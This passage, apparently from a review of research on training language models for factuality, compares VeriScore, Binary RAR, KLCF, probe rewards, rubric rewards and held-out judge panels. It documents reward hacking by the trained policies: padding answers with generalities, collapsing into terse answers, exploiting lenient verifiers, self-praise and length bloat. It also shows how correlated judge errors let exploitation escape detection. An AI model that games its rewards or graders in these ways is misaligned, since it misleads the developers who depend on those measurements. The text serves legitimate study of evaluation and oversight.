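| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
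| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The policy trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. A developer using only VeriScore would have chosen it. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that it had inflated its precision and detail scores by adding general, correct statements with little bearing on the question. VeriScore's recall term encourages this kind of padding, but here it appeared even under the precision reward, which has no such term. Padding also raises precision, because adding easy, true claims lowers the proportion of claims that are wrong.

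Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points. Chen and colleagues use this version as their main model. When they put more weight on detail (λ = 0.1), the win rate dropped below 50% again, even with the relevance term.

The detail term seems to have added eight supported claims to the average answer, which is oddly many for a term worth less than a point of precision per doubling. The table gives one result per reward with no confidence intervals, so some of the difference between neighboring rows may be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the drop in win rate from 54.4% to 36.9%.

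Two training methods also scored almost the same on VeriScore but got different results from the held-out judge, GPT-4o. A policy trained with DPO on VeriScore's rankings reached 67.8% precision, compared with 68.1% for the main model, but GPT-4o rated its answers better than the starting model's only 37.8% of the time.

GPT-4o is a less independent check on the main model, though, than on the policies trained without the relevance term, because the main model's reward already included a weaker judge's comparison of its answers with the starting model's. The 54.4% win rate shows that the improvement carries over to a stronger judge, but if both judges favor a certain style, the policy could have learned to produce that style.

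The paper gives too little attention to its detailed scores on Factory-Hard, the set chosen for difficulty. The main model's precision there rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 22.3% and 10.9 on the same questions. A small model can beat a large one on precision by omitting claims it is unsure of, but omission doesn't explain nearly twice as many supported claims.

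Training may have drawn out facts that Llama knew but had not been mentioning, the extra claims may be easy generalities, or VeriScore may be crediting false ones. GPT-4o preferred the trained model on 47.1% of these questions, its lowest rate on any of the six sets, which fits the second explanation. A sample answer in the paper, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, gives the street address twice and adds the generality that, as a major medical center, Bellevue is equipped to handle emergencies. But the answer also leaves out a riot and a fire that the starting model had described with invented-sounding details, so the training also did something useful. Human fact-checkers could have estimated the proportions of new facts, generalities and false claims by labelling a few dozen of the Factory-Hard answers.

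### A second version of the same checker

Chen and colleagues used different versions of VeriScore for training and evaluation. In training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and judged the claims. In the evaluation, they used the two smaller fine-tuned models released with the original VeriScore, one to extract claims and the other to verify them. They offer the result as partial evidence that the policy had not simply overfitted to one VeriScore judge.

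This design can test whether a policy exploits quirks specific to the training verifier. For example, if Llama-3.3-70B accepted any claim with an exact date, a policy could exploit that in training. The smaller verifier used for evaluation would probably not share the quirk, so the evaluation score would lag behind the reward.

Both versions share the method's weaknesses because they depend on Google results and leave out statements that do not look verifiable. When the search results are barely relevant to a false but plausible claim, both judges may well make the same mistake. The comparison with GPT-4o does not help detect such mistakes, because GPT-4o assessed how well an answer followed the instruction and did not look anything up. Chen and colleagues consider even the best language models unreliable judges of the facts in a long answer.

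The score identity gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose VeriScore credited 90% of true claims throughout and 20% of false ones before training. The starting score of 45.0% then means that 36% of the claims were true. If the false-credit rate stayed at 20%, the final score of 68.1% means that 69% were true. If it rose to 49%, only 47% were true, and if it rose to 56%, accuracy did not improve at all. A rise to 49% is plausible, since the figures for FactTune's biographies imply about that rate if its checker credited every true claim. The 23-point gain in VeriScore is therefore compatible with a true gain of 33 points, 11 points or none, and neither the second VeriScore nor GPT-4o can distinguish these cases.

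Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human validation and cite cost as the reason. They refer to Min and colleagues' estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, fact-checking 100 answers each from the starting and trained models would cost $800. The real price might be several times higher, because their answers have around forty claims each and cover many subjects. Even so, it would be a modest addition to a project that ran 72 high-end H100 processors at once, 32 of them just to compute VeriScore. Chen and colleagues also warn that training against one verification system may fit the policy to that system's quirks.

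### All-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, traces much of this gaming to partial credit. Its reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), gives an answer 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

To make this fast enough, they collected the evidence in advance. For each question, taken from real chat logs, they searched Google for the logged answer and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a retriever picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the policy's answer, and the model Qwen3-32B reads them alongside the answer. Training runs two to four times faster than with VeriScore as the reward because the answer doesn't have to be split into claims.

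An answer with eight true claims and two false ones has a precision of 0.8, and adding ten trivial truths raises it to 0.9. Under Binary RAR's all-or-nothing rule, both answers get 0 if the verifier detects either error, so the padding does not increase the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues claim that the design "inherently resists reward hacking" because it gives no partial credit for changes of style.

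Their own experiments show that the claim needs qualifying. Binary RAR strongly encourages short answers. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with ten claims would earn the reward 60% of the time and one with thirty claims only 21%. The KL penalty limits this effect. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and its score fell on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges the helpfulness of answers. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. They list 0.001 as the setting for their main 8-billion-parameter model, which did not collapse, so the failure probably occurred with the 4-billion-parameter one.

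A binary score alone is not enough, either. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a binary version of VeriScore, which gave 1 to answers scoring above 0.5, and found that it still lowered answer quality. When they had the Binary RAR verifier rate answers from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no, the policy exploited the verifier's tendency to rate certain styles higher. Binary RAR's advantage seems to come from combining a strict rule with a verdict on the whole answer.

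The all-or-nothing rule does not protect against errors that the verifier misses. The verifier's instructions make such misses more likely because they tell it to accept information that the documents do not mention, whereas VeriScore gives no credit for such claims. A policy trained on Binary RAR could therefore increase its reward by moving to subjects that the ten saved pages do not cover.

The evaluation would probably have exposed such a move. For long answers, GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each one against passages about the subject. A claim without support counted as a hallucination, even if nothing contradicted it. Because the evaluation used different models and a stricter rule than the training reward, it is a more independent test than a second copy of VeriScore. The table gives the main results.

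| Model and reward | Biography | WildHallucination | Average of the two | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 81.9 | 50.5 | 66.2 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 41.7 |
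| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 61.1 | 32.6 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR | 46.5 | 28.9 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 43.0 |

The first five numeric columns show hallucination rates in percent (lower is better), and the AlpacaEval column shows a win rate (higher is better). Biography and WildHallucination prompts call for long answers, and WildHallucination covers a wide range of people, places and things. PopQA and GPQA contain short questions with known answers.

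The paper's introduction reports that the larger model's hallucination rate in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the results section starts from 61.9%. The table shows that 76.2% is the rate for biographies alone and 61.9% is the average of the two long-answer benchmarks. The 39.3% reduction in the abstract refers to the average. The abstract also reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, but these are differences in percentage points. Relative to where the model started, incorrect answers fell by 62% and 43%.

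On biographies, the larger model's average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the evaluation is right, training removed about three quarters of the model's errors and almost none of its correct facts.

The short questions provide firmer evidence because their answers do not depend on a search engine. Experts wrote the GPQA questions and answers, and a program grades the model's choice by exact match. On PopQA, GPT-4.1 compares the model's reply with a known answer, which is much easier than judging a claim from search results. After training with Binary RAR, the policy said "I don't know" to 55% of the PopQA questions. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%. When it had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as before (20.6% against 20.2%), so it had become better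 at declining questions it would have answered wrongly, without gaining knowledge. This reduced false answers, but the policy may not be equally selective about the individual claims in a long biography.

The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than it looks from the headline figures. Chen, Asai and colleagues emphasize that AlpacaEval scores fell by only 1.4% with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with VeriScore. These are relative changes for the larger model, equal to drops of 0.8 and 12.5 points. The smaller model's score fell by only 3.3 points with VeriScore. More importantly, the VeriScore reward they describe has no relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that rewarding VeriScore precision alone lowers helpfulness and that adding a relevance term restores it. The experiment therefore shows that Binary RAR is better than a reward with a known flaw, but not how it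 compares with a VeriScore reward that includes a relevance term.

The training rules also complicate the comparison. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a training run if any of their benchmarks for general ability, such as AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%. They continued most runs for about 2,000 steps but stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000. The larger VeriScore model still appears in the results with a 22.8% drop, perhaps because the decline happened quickly between two checkpoints. The stopping rule is a sensible guard against overoptimization, but it detects only lost ability. A policy that learned to write false claims in a helpful, fluent style could pass all of these benchmarks and continue training.

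The stopping rule uses AlpacaEval, so AlpacaEval is not a fully held-out measure of the result. This probably has little effect on the Binary RAR figures, because those runs seem to have gone their full length without triggering the rule.

The October 2025 version of the paper reports no human fact-checking of long answers. The researchers read and compared individual answers to illustrate how the rewards behave, but all the hallucination rates for long answers came from language models.

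### Rewards that imitate the grader

Retrieval is the slow part of these rewards, and two groups removed it from training. Each group had a strong model label claims using retrieved evidence, then trained a smaller system to predict the labels and used its predictions as the reward. This saves a lot of money but makes independent evaluation harder to arrange, because the strong model is also the obvious choice of grader.

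*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a method that explicitly separates training from evaluation. During training, a reward model uses no retrieval to estimate whether each claim is true, and the model being trained also earns reward for covering a checklist of facts that the starting model is known to express correctly. The final evaluation uses retrieval.

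The two procedures differ, but both depend on Qwen2.5-72B and the same July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The model labelled the claims used to train the reward model, then computed the FActScore results in the evaluation. If Qwen2.5-72B tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the reward model can learn to accept it too, the policy can learn to produce it, and the evaluation will count it as correct.

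In KLCF, as with VeriScore, a held-out judge of overall quality showed that the policy had become too cautious, but the judge was poorly suited to checking facts. With the truthfulness reward alone, FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, but the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's only 36.8% of the time on one benchmark and 15.3% on another. Adding the checklist rewards lowered FActScore to 61.2% and raised the two win rates to 94.6% and 65.5%.

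*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) derives its reward from *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Earlier research had found that activations often carry information about whether a statement is true, even when the model cannot reliably answer correctly if asked. The method was tested on the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3.

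1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. The policy receives a suspect claim and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, then writes a short passage to that effect.
3. A further probe estimates whether the retraction or correction succeeded. Its estimate provides the reward, subject to checks that the passage is readable and specific.

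Prasad and colleagues trained the probes on about five million claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labeled with the help of web search. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the trained probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

The trained policy on its own hallucinated 10% less than the starting model, which accounts for 10 points of the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations. Another 35 points came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the errors that these passages resolved. The full reduction also requires the policy to write 32 versions of each passage, from which the probes help choose the best. The 10% is the figure to compare with the other training methods, and it is small. Gemini found no support for 22.9% of the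 starting model's claims in the data used to train the probes. If that rate held for the test questions, a 10% reduction would lower it by about 2.3 points.

The 58% figure comes from grading by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompts and search tools that had produced the labels for the probes. Because Gemini never supplied the reward directly, its grades can reveal a policy that has learned to exploit the probes' errors. Like KLCF's grader, however, it cannot reveal its own errors that reached the reward through those labels. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same system makes most of the labels consistent by construction.

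They checked more carefully than the other groups whether the reward still worked on the trained policy. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could change what it wrote but could not hide an error by changing its own activations. After training, they ran the probes on the trained policy's activations instead and used them to choose among 32 candidate passages. The share of successful corrections and retractions, as graded by Gemini, was essentially the same with either model's activations, although they tested this on only one training run.

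Prasad and colleagues also retested the probes that find suspect claims, which were not used in the reward. Of the claims that the probes flagged as false in the trained policy's answers, Gemini also labeled 85% false, and the probes caught 56% of the false claims that Gemini found. With the corrections kept out of the answers, the figures were 88% and 61%. Before training, the probe that judges whether a claim is false had scored 0.94 out of 1, but on a different statistic and on claims that Gemini had already marked out, so the figures do not show whether it became less accurate.

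Other measurements make simple forms of gaming unlikely. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer without corrections, against 63.6 for the starting model, so it did not improve by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 answer pairs, Gemini preferred the trained policy 50.9% of the time. Gemini's grades for the corrections also improved during training, mostly in the first 300 of 360 steps. If the policy had been learning mainly to fool the probes, its reward would have risen without the grades improving.

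Prasad and colleagues report extensive manual auditing of Gemini's verdicts on claims and on the attempted corrections. This auditing supports the 58% figure more strongly if it included answers from the trained policy, because Gemini's error rate may be different on those answers.

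## A panel of held-out judges followed through training

Most of the online studies graded only the finished policy. With an automatic judge, it is practical to grade a policy many times during training, which can show when the training score and the judge's score begin to diverge. Two groups led by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, did this in 2026. Both trained policies on rubrics instead of claim checkers. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, whereas a claim checker assesses only what the answer says. This difference affects what a policy can exploit.

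### Rubric rewards, two training verifiers and a panel

A medical rubric might ask whether the answer names at least three symptoms, advises the reader to see a doctor, and explains why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy. A language model called the verifier reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight w, and with g = 1 for "met" and g = 0 for "not met",

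reward = [ Σ w·g over desirable criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable criteria ] / Σ |w|

The policy therefore earns credit for including desired content and for leaving out prohibited content. If an answer meets criteria with weights 5 and 3 and misses one with weight 2, its reward is 0.8.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same. A panel of three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy during training but never supplied its reward.

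Before training, they compared both verifiers with the panel's majority vote on the starting model's answers. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| Verifier | Domain | Agrees with panel | Credits what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
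| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The undeserved credit looks modest because it is measured as a share of all criteria, including those the answers met. The panel scored the starting model at about 25% in medicine and 30% in science. If roughly 75% and 70% of the criteria were unmet, the weak verifier wrongly gave credit for about 14% of the unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science.

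### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can come from better answers, undeserved credit, or both. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts every 25 training steps and identified the criteria that the training verifier credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

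Suppose the verifier credits criteria A and B at one checkpoint, and A, C, D and E at the next. The new credits are C, D and E, with weights 3, 2 and 5. All three panel members reject C, two reject D, and all three accept E. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%, since only C counts. D is excluded because the panel's rejection isn't unanimous, and A is excluded because the verifier had already credited it at the earlier checkpoint, even if that credit was wrong.

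With the weak verifier, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. It showed no upward trend with the strong verifier, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science. Using larger policies did not prevent the rise. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

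The rate can rise without any increase in undeserved credit. If one interval brings 100 new credits and the panel rejects 39, the rate is 39%. If real learning then slows and a later interval brings 60 new credits, of which the panel again rejects 39, the rate is 65%. This cannot fully explain the rise here, since Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of incorrect credits also grew. A team using this measure should record the counts as well as the rate.

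The panel's scores follow a similar pattern for the weak medical run, as do scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 graded answers to a fixed set of 1,000 prompts. Scores are in percent.

| Training step | Panel score, weak verifier | HealthBench, weak verifier | HealthBench, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
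| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

In training with the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaks at step 200 and then declines, while the training verifier's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy lost 25% of its gain by step 450, but the scores in their table give 19%. The drop is only 1.5 points, though the score stays below its peak at all five later checkpoints. An audit of only the final model would have found a gain of more than six points and missed the decline.

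The undeserved credits fell into three groups. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that satisfied only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a broad match of topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4 classified the errors, so the categories reflect the judgment of only one panel member. The errors resemble those Min and colleagues found in a claim checker, whose judge tended to credit a plausible statement when the retrieved text did not settle it.

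### A better verifier applying the same rubric

With the strong verifier, the training score and the panel's score rose together and the HealthBench score improved, so the training had worked as judged by the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained medical model's answers with the starting model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

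The rubric-free judges also rated both sets of answers on several dimensions from 1 to 7.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The drop in factual correctness could have happened without a larger share of the claims being wrong, because the scale counts errors: an answer gets 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, so a model with the same error rate would make nearly three times as many errors and score lower.

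Mahmoud and colleagues' claim counts suggest that much of the drop happened this way. They followed 200 prompts over eight checkpoints and correlated changes in rubric score with changes in the answers to the same prompt. The total number of claims rose with the rubric score (r = 0.42), as did the number of incorrect claims (r = 0.18), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the score (r = −0.03). If these counts are right, accuracy per claim did not improve as the reward rose, and a reader who relies on the whole answer meets more false statements than before.

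The 78.4% figure also depends partly on the instructions to the rubric-free judges, who were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it builds some of the result into the comparison. The judges had no documents to check against, so they could count only the errors they recognized from memory.

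A better verifier cannot resolve this conflict, because the rubric itself causes it. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by type. Presence criteria, which reward including something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added about 13 points to the score and the second removed about 0.2, so even a perfect verifier would have rewarded the policy for the combined change.

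The strong verifier reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The rating fell by only 0.24 points when the medical model trained with the strong verifier answered HealthBench questions. A likely reason is that the answers grew only 1.7-fold on those questions. Mahmoud and colleagues associate the weaker effects on HealthBench with its more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the milder ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the rubric-free judges never saw them.

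Some rubrics contain criteria that explicitly require correct statements, and the share of these that the trained model met rose from 36% to 39%. Judges from the same panel therefore reported slightly better correctness when they used a rubric, even though their factual ratings without one got worse. Human fact-checkers would be needed to decide which result was closer to the truth, but the study had none check the trained models' answers.

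Rubrics pay mainly for coverage, so a policy gains by writing more, whereas under FActScore it can gain by writing less.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models takes money and access that some teams lack. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

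At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy with the rubric and without it:

self-internalization gap = average of [ log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric) ], per token

The gap is normally negative because the rubric makes these answers more likely. If the average log-probability per token is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns during training to include what the rubric requires without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

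The self-internalization gap followed the panel's score closely, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 within each of the four main runs. Two curves that both rise early and then flatten can easily be highly correlated, so the timing of the peak is a harder test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint each time, so it gave no reason to stop training early.

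The comparison needs good rubric-guided answers, and the policy could produce them from the start. When shown the medical rubric, the untrained model scored 75% with the panel, about twice the highest score the weakly verified policy reached without it. The rubric-guided score stayed high throughout training, so the two kinds of answer were not becoming more similar merely because the rubric-guided ones got worse.

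But this signal inherits any flaws in the rubric. In the strong medical run it kept improving to the end, although rubric-free judges preferred the starting model's answers. It also doesn't measure whether a statement is true, because a policy can assign a false sentence as high a probability as a true one. It would also be hard to use with FActScore or VeriScore. A team can put a rubric in the policy's instructions because the rubric exists before the answer, but a claim checker extracts its claims from the finished answer.

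### Two judges every twenty steps

In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues used a simpler arrangement. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to prompts outside the training data. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token, so it was affordable for periodic checks but not for grading every training answer.

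Besides the two scores, they tracked the *overclaim fraction*, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the held-out judge rejects. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy at step 600, the training judge credited 87.7% of the criteria for desirable content and the held-out judge credited 48.7%. The overclaim fraction was 41.5%, and only the held-out judge credited another 2.5% of the criteria. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the 39-point gap between the scores, just as the gap between a claim checker and the truth equals undeserved credit minus withheld credit. Here the withheld credit offsets very little of the undeserved credit.

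On the full medical benchmark, the held-out score rose to 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. The science policy deteriorated more. Its held-out score fell about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%. Late in training, all its answers ran to the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Anyone who read a handful of them or plotted answer length would have noticed the problem.

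To counter this, Yang and colleagues leave a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step, so that a shortcut aimed at one criterion earns reward less reliably. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average held-out score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

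Stopping the ordinary runs earlier would have achieved more than adding dropout. They had already reached 31.2% and 67.5%, higher than the dropout runs' late averages. Choosing a checkpoint by its peak overstates its score slightly, but probably not by the ten points that separate the science figures. The dropout runs' peaks were similar or slightly higher. The benefit of dropout is that a team loses less if it trains for too long, and the team can use the held-out judge to tell when to stop.

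### Can a judge's bias create the divergence?

The held-out judge also makes mistakes, so Yang and colleagues look at whether its scores rise or fall rather than how high they are. They argue that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it cannot make them fall while the training judge's scores rise.

The score identity allows a stricter test. Let p now be the share of criteria that the answers really meet, a the share of met criteria that a judge credits, and b the share of unmet criteria that it credits. The identity rearranges to

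score = b + (a − b)·p

A judge with fixed error rates scales real changes instead of shifting them by a constant. Its score still moves in the same direction as p, as long as it credits met criteria more often than unmet ones. Two such judges must therefore rise and fall together, so the argument holds when two judges' scores move in opposite directions.

It does not hold when both scores rise and the gap between them widens. For example, a lenient training judge might have a = 0.95 and b = 0.15, and a strict held-out judge a = 0.60 and b = 0.05. If p improves from 0.30 to 0.50, the training score rises from 0.39 to 0.55 and the held-out score from 0.22 to 0.33. The gap grows by five points even though neither judge has changed and the policy has only improved.

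The argument also fails if a judge's error rates depend on how the policy writes. Suppose the held-out judge credits 90% of met criteria in short answers but only 70% in long ones, and never credits an unmet criterion. If the policy's answers get longer but still meet half the criteria, the held-out score falls from 45% to 35%. If the training judge gives long answers higher scores, its score rises at the same time, and the two curves diverge in the way that Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of exploitation.

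They acknowledge this weakness and offer other evidence. The ordinary policy lagged furthest behind the dropout policies on criteria that required substance, such as comparisons and limitations, and its answers late in training had become formulaic. This evidence is convincing for the science policy. The medical decline was only a few points, so a shift in the held-out judge's error rates could explain more of it.

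Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than divergence, because no gap appears when both share the weakness that the policy exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such exploitation by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer praised itself, and training a 4-billion-parameter policy on the biased scores. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when exploitation began. It began in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478.

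On an instruction-following benchmark, the policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7, against 33.3 for one trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a held-out language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge may have ranked the worse policy higher because it favored some of the same traits that the policy had learned to produce. In a second setting, with medical prompts, Arena-Hard scored the self-praising policy lower, so judges do not always share this weakness.

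### How many errors the judges share

Held-out verifiers are useful because a team can run them often. Each checkpoint in Mahmoud and colleagues' study has 300 answers with perhaps 26 criteria each, or about 7,800 verdicts per judge. The study also used expert labels on other models' answers, including about 3,200 labels in medicine. That many labels would have covered less than half of one checkpoint, and the weak medical run had 19 checkpoints after the start. No human team could have produced these curves at a comparable price. But relying on held-out verifiers is risky because models tend to make the same mistakes.

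The usual measure starts from each judge's list of right and wrong verdicts and calculates how strongly the errors of each pair of judges are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

With ρ = 0, three judges count as three, and with ρ = 1 they count as one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known better answer. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, since frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for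 three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier judges and small open models was only 0.07.

These correlations suggest how much exploitation a held-out judge would miss. If two frontier judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, whenever one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. When a small open judge with an error rate of 34% is wrong, a frontier judge with an error rate of 11% is also wrong only about 14% of the time. If a policy gains 20 points of undeserved credit from its training judge, the gap between the training and held-out judges' scores grows by about 17 points when the training judge is small and the held-out judge is a frontier model, but by only 8 when both are frontier models. This assumes that the held-out judge shares the errors a policy learns to exploit as often as it shares ordinary errors, which nobody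 has measured.

A stronger training judge makes fewer errors, but a strong held-out judge is then less likely to notice those that remain. The flat exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B could therefore reflect less exploitation, exploitation that is harder to detect, or both. GPT-OSS-120B is much stronger than the small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested, so the low correlation of 0.07 probably does not apply to it.

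Results on a task closer to fact-checking are no more encouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is essentially how a claim checker tests a claim against its evidence. Their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 human annotators per item. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they still differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators, treated as interchangeable, are equivalent to between four and six independent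 ones on the same kinds of task.

The evidence on mixing model families is less consistent. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to validate labels for online shopping data, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges were still worth only 2.6 independent ones. Adding a second family probably helps, but it is only a weak guarantee of independence. A second implementation of the same checker, like the one Chen and colleagues used with VeriScore, is weaker still because the search step stays the same.

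### The panel against human graders

Mahmoud and colleagues did compare their judges with people. Medical and science experts had marked criteria as passed or failed for 100 prompts in each domain, and every judge graded the same answers. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the "pass" and "fail" labels. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the judge's verdicts with that label that match the experts' and the share of the experts' verdicts with that label that the judge matches. A judge that agrees perfectly with the experts scores 100.

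| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, unanimous verdicts | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, which is within the range that human graders reach with one another on similar tasks, so disagreements among the experts may prevent any judge from scoring much higher. Mahmoud and colleagues say the results support treating the exploitation rate as a conservative lower bound on what human graders would find.

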